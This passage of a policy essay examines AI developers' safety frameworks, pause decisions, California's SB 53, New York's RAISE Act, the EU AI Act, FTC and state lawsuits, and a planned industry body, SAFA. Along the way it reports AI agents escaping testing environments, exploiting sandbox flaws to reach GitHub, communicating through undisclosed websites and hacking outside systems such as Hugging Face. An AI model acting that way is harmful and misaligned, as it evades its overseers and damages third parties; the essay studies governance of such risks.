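OpenAI wrote in August that it needed an approach that went beyond its current framework. Anthropic's policy still had an appendix of commitments about competitors. Those commitments might have covered the November delay if the company thought it was leading the race and saw a significant risk of catastrophe. But Amodei presented the delay as a proactive choice, and whether those conditions are met depends on what Anthropic's leaders believe.

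Even when a framework required a pause, the developer decided when to end it. OpenAI set the new security requirements, judged that it had met them and restarted its largest run three weeks after its first warning about Astra. It may have judged correctly, but critics had already disputed whether it had applied its framework properly to an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex.

Academics who commented on the decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra mostly welcomed it, but several wanted someone other than OpenAI to make the final decision. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford called it "great news" but wanted independent oversight of such choices. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found the debate odd, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes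 failed.

Pause clauses seem to predict pauses poorly. Anthropic dropped its broad promise to pause in February, then paused twice within the year. The companies' restraint is probably due more to the summer's incidents, a Senate investigation into the Hugging Face attack, and growing public alarm than to their frameworks. That restraint may fade as memory of the incidents fades, which Gunningham thought happened in the chemical industry after Bhopal.

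### The chief executives' statements of 12 September

Between OpenAI's two pauses, the heads of the leading American developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another, as Berkowitz (2026) recounts in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Amodei published an essay at 10 a.m. arguing that developers needed to pace their work and warning that rogue agents could take over the internet in as little as six months. Elon Musk, whose company had stayed out of earlier calls to slow down, wrote that "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at 12:30 p.m., and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wrote that evening that the direction was correct but the details needed work.

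None of these endorsements committed a company to slow down by a particular amount or date. Amodei did make one specific promise, to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's, and by November he reported that this had begun. Altman said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do.

David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, their statements were "just another bid for regulatory capture". Regulatory capture happens when companies bend regulation to serve their own interests, for example by supporting rules that their smaller competitors can't afford to follow.

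### Does good practice spread by example?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that one careful company can raise standards across the industry, which he calls a "Race to the Top". Other companies can adopt safety methods that Anthropic publishes. Good practices also attract talented staff. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists can sometimes have a similar effect.

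The spread of safety frameworks offers him some support. OpenAI published one three months after Anthropic, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. However, most of the other frameworks came out around the Seoul deadline, so government pressure probably also mattered. Escape clauses spread too. Anthropic added one about competitors in October 2024, Google DeepMind made its safeguards conditional on other developers four months later, and OpenAI added a clause in April 2025. The timing doesn't prove that they copied one another, but a company that sets an example for others can also make it easier for them to weaken their commitments.

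Amodei acknowledges that his strategy works best for a company in the lead, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, makes the more basic objection that Anthropic therefore encourages competitors to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. He thinks the safety gains do not justify the faster race, because he considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate". He likes the recruitment effect but suspects that some candidates praise a practice mainly to show that they would fit in at Anthropic.

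Amodei and Lifland disagree most about how much safety is enough. If good engineering and moderate caution can make the risks very small, as Amodei believes, then spreading Anthropic's practices would do much good. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that making the risks that small would require slowing down for many years. On that view, a six-week delay helps but is far too short, and the United States would probably need an agreement with China.

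After Sacks's dare, both companies slowed some of their work without waiting for a law, which answers part of his charge. But a costly voluntary act can also help a company win favourable regulation, as DuPont's offer to stop making CFCs did. Amodei announced Anthropic's delay in an essay that called for legislation.

His proposal somewhat weakens the suspicion of capture. He wants developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one, which would set back the leading companies most. He also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm even if they comply with the legislation. Anthropic's own trial uses a much shorter waiting period of 14 days.

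## What can outsiders do when an AI developer breaks a pledge?

Outsiders can usually act against an AI developer that breaks a safety pledge only if a law makes the pledge binding or the company misled people about it. In the United States, most of this power belongs to state attorneys general. California can fine a large developer at most $1 million per violation for breaking the developer's own safety framework, and the developer can rewrite that framework whenever it likes. Lawsuits over misleading statements could cost a company far more and force it to change how it works.

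| Route | Who can act | What they must show | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | State attorney general | The developer broke its framework, misled people about it, or failed to publish or report something | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | State attorney general and a new state office | Much the same | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
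| EU AI Act | European Commission | The developer broke its duties under the Act or withheld information | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's unfair competition law | State attorney general and other public prosecutors | Unlawful, unfair or misleading conduct | $2,500 per violation, plus court-ordered changes |
| Federal consumer protection law | Federal Trade Commission | A claim was likely to mislead consumers | Usually an order first, then over $50,000 for each breach of it |
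| Federal securities law | Investors and the financial regulator | A materially false statement to investors | For a false prospectus, the investors' losses |

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), its main duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 calculations. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. A risk is catastrophic if it could contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to over $1 billion of property damage.

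SB 53 makes the promise binding, but the company still decides what to promise. A framework has to cover ten subjects, including danger thresholds, safeguards and the security of model weights, but the law sets no minimum standard for any of them. For example, a company must describe its approach to using outside assessors, but it doesn't have to hire any. The duties also cover only models above the computing threshold, so a company that trained a dangerous model with less computing power could leave it out of its framework.

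SB 53 is stricter about disclosure. Developers must summarise their risk assessments by the time they release a new frontier model. A delay like the three weeks Google took to publish Gemini 2.5 Pro's model card would probably now break the law. They also must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks or about their compliance, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

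Under California's SB 53, only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, which is capped at $1 million per violation. Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2026), a later copy of the law, has the same cap. Suppose that delaying a model by a week would cost a developer $50 million in sales. Even if the developer was certain to be caught for not delaying, the fines would exceed those lost sales only if a court found more than 50 violations, and SB 53 doesn't specify how to count them.

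The Hugging Face break-in in July 2026 exposed another gap in SB 53. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that state officials said the incident fell below the law's reporting threshold. Developers must report four kinds of incident, three of which involve death, injury or the harm from a catastrophe. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. An AI system can break into another company without causing any of these incidents. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, told Pho that the governor should have signed his earlier, broader bill instead of vetoing it.

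### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of SB 53 came within weeks. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as "High" risk for cybersecurity, although OpenAI said in its safety report, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, that it had no definitive evidence the model had reached that level.

OpenAI's framework required special safeguards for such models, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards and had therefore broken the law. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, sets out the company's reply:

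- The framework's wording was "ambiguous". OpenAI had meant to require the safeguards only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods.
- GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in tests, and OpenAI's internal experts agreed.
- OpenAI had explained what it meant in the safety report, and it was confident that it had complied with SB 53.

OpenAI also acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model already led the rankings for completing tasks independently. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

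The critics seem to have the better argument about the process, since OpenAI could have clarified the framework before releasing the model but did so in a report published with the release. Without a reliable test of autonomy, outsiders have a harder time judging whether the model needed the safeguards.

California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny that he was investigating, and no official ruling seems to have followed. Still, OpenAI had to defend itself against a possible fine. xAI had faced no such risk a few months earlier, because SB 53 was not yet in force and California could not have fined the company for breaking its framework. In August 2025, xAI published a rule against releasing any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a particular honesty test. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing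 the limits of their own safety commitments*. xAI argued that the rule didn't apply to a model designed for coding.

### When a company rewrites its framework

A developer can change a framework it finds inconvenient. If the change is material, SB 53 requires the developer to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but nobody has to approve the change. The wording seems to let a company weaken a safeguard, release a model the next day and publish the new framework four weeks later, although a court might not accept that reading.

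Companies can also keep their more demanding promises out of the legally binding document. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, describes it as much thinner than the company's Responsible Scaling Policy because it contains risk levels but attaches no binding safeguards to them. Anthropic's broad promise to pause, which it dropped in February 2026, was therefore part of a voluntary policy. That policy may still have some legal force under the ban on misleading statements, because a company that lied about following it could be misleading the public about how it manages catastrophic risk.

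Making a promise binding can thus lead a company to promise less, and it can also affect how the company judges its own models. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous abilities, though he did not think this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements. OpenAI's defence of GPT-5.3-Codex depended on a judgement that the model lacked one such ability, long-range autonomy.

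Higher fines would not solve this problem, and might make it worse, unless someone other than the company set a minimum standard. The policy writer Dean Ball thinks SB 53's lack of prescribed standards is arguably a strength, because the technology is changing too quickly for legislators to know what the best rules are. Gallagher agrees that legislators shouldn't write the technical standards, but argues that companies that write their own will converge on the weakest ones.

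### New York and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act largely copies California's law. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the two states require identical frameworks and reports on new models, so New York's law does little to stop a company from writing a framework with little substance.

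New York has reduced its penalties too. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* lists maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the original version. A company that fails to file required disclosures about itself pays $1,000 a day.

New York's Act differs from California's mainly in creating a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services. The office can write further rules and enforce parts of the Act, while the state's attorney general enforces other parts, according to the law firm Davis Polk. A permanent office could develop the expertise to question a company's judgements about its own models, whereas California's attorney general would have to assemble that expertise for each case.

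Federal law could displace both. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws but did not propose a federal requirement for safety frameworks in their place. SB 53, by its own terms, gives way wherever federal law pre-empts it.

The European Union's penalties are much larger. Its AI Act imposes safety duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, and a company can show that it meets them by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. Companies that don't sign the code must still comply with the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Like the two state laws, the code requires companies to write a safety framework and follow it.

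Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine their developers. The maximum fine for a company with a worldwide turnover of $20 billion would be $600 million, 600 times California's limit for one violation. Sales restrictions could cost the company even more. Meta must also comply with the Act, but has to show its compliance in some other way.

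### Suing over misleading statements

Laws against deception can apply to promises that no AI law covers. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for records on safety incidents, privacy policies and the risks of autonomous AI, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* (2026). Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reports that the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives later that month. A subpoena is a demand for evidence and does not mean the FTC has found a violation.

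The FTC has to show that a claim was likely to mislead reasonable consumers and would matter to their decisions, but it doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. It usually can't fine a company for a first offence, but it can obtain an order, which typically lasts 20 years, and seek a fine for each breach of it. Such an order could bind a developer more tightly than its own framework, because the developer can't change its terms by itself.

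On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws rather than SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies while assuring the public that it tested models in secure environments under constant oversight. He also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped.

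Bonta wants a judge to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up profits from the risky practices, as Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. The unfair competition law also allows fines of up to $2,500 per violation. If a court counted one violation for each of 10,000 customers who relied on a misleading statement, the maximum fine would be $25 million. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI developer had identified. It also said it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the incident.

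A broken promise can be hard to challenge as deception, because a company that honestly meant to pause, then changed its mind and said so, may have misled nobody. Smokers faced a similar difficulty with the Frank Statement. Claims about what a company is already doing, such as monitoring its agents, are easier to challenge because investigators can compare them with its records. The nuisance claim against OpenAI avoids the difficulty because it concerns the danger to the public, whatever the company promised.

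At least eight other states were already suing OpenAI, mostly over harm to people who used ChatGPT. Florida's suit, filed in June, seeks up to $10,000 per violation and names the chief executive, Sam Altman, personally, according to PPC Land (2026).

California also has unusual power over OpenAI because the company began as a charity. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, California Attorney General Bonta negotiated concessions that he said would ensure it prioritised safety (*Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). He couldn't have used a restructuring to get the same concessions from most of OpenAI's competitors, because they were never charities.

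Once a developer sells shares to the public, the Securities Act of 1933 lets investors who buy newly issued shares recover losses caused by a materially false statement in the prospectus. They don't have to prove that the company intended to deceive them. But the law compensates investors for financial losses, so if a company broke a safety promise and its shares rose, shareholders would have nothing to recover, even if the public was in more danger.

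### Finding out about a breach

SB 53 makes it easier for insiders to tell prosecutors about breaches. A developer may not punish employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents for reporting to the attorney general that it has violated the law, if they have reasonable cause to believe it has. Violations include breaking its own framework. If an employee sues and shows that reporting contributed to a punishment, the company must prove that it would have taken the same action without the report. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

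Subpoenas can also expose breaches. California Attorney General Bonta served one on OpenAI on 29 September 2026 (*Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). His complaint says the company has since admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling by supplying little beyond public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Forcing disclosure can be slow, and courts took decades to extract the tobacco companies' files.

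Critics can sometimes use a published framework without going to court. Days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Calvin told Fortune (2026) that the model involved seemed to meet the framework's "Critical" cybersecurity threshold. He asked whether OpenAI would put the required safeguards in place before continuing. Less than two weeks later, OpenAI announced that a forthcoming model might be Critical and paused some of its work. OpenAI might have done this anyway because of the break-in, but Calvin was able to use the framework to ask a precise question in public.

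Independent evaluators working inside a company, as Anthropic now allows, could find problems before they cause harm. But SB 53 doesn't require developers to let evaluators in, and a company that does can limit what they see or publish.

California has started to prepare for more formal audits. According to the trade publication CIO Dive, its governor signed laws in September 2026 that create a register of AI auditors, set standards for their independence, and set out how outside organisations can check AI systems against state law. Such audits may achieve little if the rules are weak. Gallagher expects that an auditor would probably find Anthropic compliant with its legal framework, because she thinks the company designed the framework to be easy to pass.

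## Could an AI industry standards body work as INPO did?

An AI industry standards body is unlikely to match INPO unless a regulator or an insurer acts on its findings. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to found one, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), but they haven't said what it could do to a company that broke its rules. It could still give developers common rules for testing models and reporting incidents.

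### How the plan developed

The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. In July 2026 Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, called on the United States to create a standards body that the industry would mostly fund and the federal government would oversee. It would work in two stages:

1. Companies whose models passed certain capability thresholds would voluntarily share new models up to 30 days before release. The body would test whether a model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and whether it tried to deceive people or get around its safeguards.
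2. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could release it in the American market.

The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers. Hassabis wanted it running before the end of the year, with a majority of independent members on its board, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

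Within a week the Trump administration was weighing an independent regulator of this kind, Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported. But a draft executive order stalled. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia opposed the order, and that the White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further.

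Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were already talking when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for coordination on 12 September, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies planned to proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch the group by the end of the year or early in 2027. By early December they had not announced a launch.

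李 lists four planned functions:

- supporting outside tests of models before release
- setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- spelling out how developers should carry out the voluntary commitments they have already made
- accrediting independent auditors.

The third function could settle disputes such as the one over Gemini 2.5 Pro, when nobody had specified how soon after a release Google had to publish a model card. The working group had not decided who could join or whether SAFA would run tests itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already does some testing, but several members of the group doubted it had the resources to do enough.

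The three companies already belong to an industry association, the Frontier Model Forum, which they founded with Microsoft in 2023. It publishes technical reports and helps members share information. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that the companies were using the Forum to detect Chinese competitors who were training on their models' outputs. The Forum doesn't inspect, rate or penalise its members. One person who had worked with it doubted that another organisation would solve much, since companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by setting up a new institution.

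### What SAFA would borrow from Wall Street

The founders' model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, describe it as an industry-funded body that oversees brokerage firms under the supervision of a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). FINRA's power depends on the law, which generally requires firms that sell securities to the American public to be members, so expelling a firm puts it out of that business.

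| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | SAFA, as reported in September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must companies take part? | Yes | Not at first, but later to sell in the US | Undecided |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension, expulsion, and bars on individuals | Later, exclusion from the US market | Not announced |
| Government supervision | SEC | Federal agencies | None |

Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, confirms that nobody has set out SAFA's enforcement powers. As reported, SAFA therefore has none of the three features that make FINRA hard to ignore.

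Even with those features, FINRA has a mixed record. In *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026), FINRA's former enforcement chief Brad Bennett complains that its fines are too low and that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label risky firms "restricted", it labelled none, although SLCG, a consultancy that works with securities lawyers, thought at least 13 deserved the label.

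A supervisor can at least correct a lenient self-regulatory body. The SEC's 1996 enforcement action against FINRA's predecessor led to a public majority on its board. In November 2026 FINRA asked the SEC to let industry representatives hold the majority again, according to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules Imposed After 1996 SEC Enforcement* (2026). FINRA needs the SEC's permission for that change, but SAFA's founders could presumably make a similar one by agreeing among themselves.

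Giving SAFA similar powers would be difficult. Kahn notes that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory bodies. An AI body would therefore need either a new law or a place under a financial regulator, which the administration considered in July. The Constitution also limits the government's power to delegate to private organisations, and the law scholar Kevin Frazier has written a paper on whether a FINRA for AI would survive a constitutional challenge (Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026)).

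### The comparison with INPO

INPO is a better comparison than FINRA for a body concerned with accidents, and it worked without legal powers of its own. It relied on six conditions, some of which AI developers could reproduce.

| Condition behind INPO | Does AI have an equivalent now? | Could it acquire one? |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors with wide access | Partly, at Anthropic | Yes, if companies agree |
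| Ratings that other chief executives see | No, only public grades from outsiders | Yes, quickly |
| An insurer that charges for poor ratings | No | Probably only if a law required insurance |
| A regulator that can shut a plant | Partly, through improvised orders | Yes, through legislation |
| Similar operators that barely compete | Similar technology, but fierce competition | Unlikely |
| Losses shared after one accident | Partly | Yes, probably after a serious accident |

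INPO's inspectors spend two weeks watching how people run a plant. Hassabis proposed testing models shortly before release, but several of the worst incidents of 2026 happened earlier, inside the companies. Kahn describes one that an inspector who saw only finished models would have missed. An unreleased OpenAI model received conflicting instructions about where to post a result, one of which was to use GitHub, a website for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding and exploiting flaws in its sealed environment to reach the site.

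The independent evaluators now working inside Anthropic are a closer match for INPO's inspectors, though Anthropic chose to invite them. SAFA could make such access a condition of membership. INPO borrows many of its inspectors from other utilities, which would be much harder in AI because a visiting engineer could learn a competitor's secrets. SAFA would need its own experts, and most people with the right skills have ties to a developer. Paul Christiano, who was considered as a scientific adviser, sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI.

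SAFA's planned functions do not include rating its members. The Future of Life Institute grades developers publicly but does not inspect them. Private ratings based on inspections would cost little to introduce, but they might have less effect than INPO's. Utilities served separate regions, so they gained no customers when another plant did badly. AI developers compete for customers, so one would have a reason to leak a rival's poor rating, and members might press inspectors to be lenient.

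The nuclear operators' mutual insurer charges less for plants with good INPO ratings, and a utility that left INPO would risk losing its cover. AI developers have no such shared insurer. A law requiring them to insure against the harm their models cause would give insurers a reason to ask for SAFA's findings, though insurers would still struggle to price a catastrophe that has never happened.

**A regulator.** The nuclear regulator had clear authority to close a plant. The American government has shown that it can stop an AI model. In June 2026 an export-control order froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and Axios reports that the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established procedure. OpenAI then agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted. These episodes gave developers reason to fear government action, but a company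 that ignored a bad report from SAFA couldn't tell whether an order would follow.

Amodei has proposed an agency, like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block unsafe models. Such an agency would come closest to having the role that the nuclear regulator had at Peach Bottom.

The founding companies build their models in similar ways, but they compete directly for customers and staff. They have cooperated against copying, which costs all three of them money. A company would give up more by sharing a safety method that also revealed how it trains its models.

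**Shared losses.** News emerged in September 2026 that OpenAI's agents had used more than ten previously undisclosed websites to communicate without permission. That week, Anthropic disclosed a fourth case of one of its models hacking outside systems during a test (The Star, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission has subpoenaed both companies, so each has some reason to worry about the other's next mistake. But California sued only OpenAI, and neither company has lost permission to operate.

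A shared threat can also be a reason to keep quiet, as it was for the tobacco companies. The Star reports that OpenAI officials knew for weeks that agents had hijacked a German website, but didn't disclose it. SAFA's reporting rules would help most if they required companies to report incidents to someone outside the industry.

### Companies outside the body

Every American nuclear utility joined INPO, but SAFA's first round of assessments is expected to leave out Meta and many open-weight developers, whose models anyone can download and run. Gold (2026) reports in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* that Zuckerberg advised President Trump against the idea.

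The three founders had the highest overall grades in the Future of Life Institute's July index, so SAFA would not start with the adverse selection that affected Responsible Care. But it would have no power over the developers with the lowest grades, several of which are Chinese. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which nearly matched the best American models. Hassabis told Axios that open models could have dangerous hacking, biological and nuclear capabilities within 18 months, beyond any government's control.

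Non-members could also gain on members who were waiting for tests. A 30-day review would use up a third of a developer's three-month lead, or less if it overlapped with the company's own testing. Members might then invoke the clauses in their safety frameworks that let them relax safeguards when rivals don't have similar ones.

Those clauses are also the best argument for a small body. A common standard with credible checks would let each founder know what the other two were doing and make it harder for any of them to use the others as an excuse.

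Only compulsory testing would apply to companies that refuse to join. Hassabis wants it to cover leading models from any country, whether open or closed. Kahn points out that this still wouldn't stop a government from developing a dangerous model for its own military, since the government wouldn't need to sell the model in the United States.

### Objections and replies

Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails but objected to who would write them (The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026)). The concern is reasonable, because fixed costs take up a larger share of a small company's revenue. A $5 million review would cost 5% of annual revenue for a developer that brings in $100 million a year,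 but only 0.05% for one that brings in $10 billion.

Hassabis replies that his scheme would exempt models below the capability thresholds, including most from start-ups and universities, and put open-source representatives on the board. This answers much of the objection if the board is independent, but if the three founders set the thresholds, they could decide which competitors to burden. SAFA could at least charge smaller members less, as INPO does by basing its fees on the number of reactors.

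Antitrust law is a harder problem for a standards body without government oversight. Publishing a safety standard carries fairly little risk, but an agreement to delay products, or to shut out a company that failed an audit, could look like collusion. FINRA has more protection because Congress authorised bodies of its kind and the SEC approves its rules. By giving up federal oversight, SAFA may have lost the legal protection it would need for its most useful powers, including a coordinated slowdown.

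Critics also worry that SAFA would forestall a law. In survey experiments by Malhotra and colleagues, modest self-regulation weakened support for strict rules, which suggests that SAFA could have this effect. David Sacks, the former Trump administration official, liked Hassabis's idea partly because he preferred it to direct government regulation. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, argues from the history of finance that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but can't replace public oversight.

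The founders can answer that they have asked for laws too. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Amodei, Hassabis and Sam Altman of OpenAI all want outside testing and a body that can limit access to dangerous models. On 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules and promised to support state legislation until Congress acts (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). It also backed some bills it had previously declined to endorse. These statements make it less likely that SAFA is simply a way to avoid regulation, though politicians who oppose a law could still cite SAFA as a reason not to pass it.

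The best argument for SAFA is speed. Hassabis suggests updating the tests about every three months, and Congress could hardly change a statute that often. The government's own testing centre is also unsettled. Its director resigned in July after about three months in the job. *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* (Borak, 2026) reports Google DeepMind and Anthropic's argument that fast-moving industry practice can prevent a race to the bottom. However, the companies were describing practices developed alongside government oversight.

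INPO opened only nine months after Three Mile Island, but the nuclear regulator already existed and was writing new rules for every plant, whereas SAFA would have to start without a regulator. Kahn reports that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, understood the practical case for a voluntary start but wanted a precise plan for making the system compulsory and independent audits of whether companies met its standards. The plan for SAFA, as reported in September, includes accrediting auditors but sets no date for making anything compulsory.
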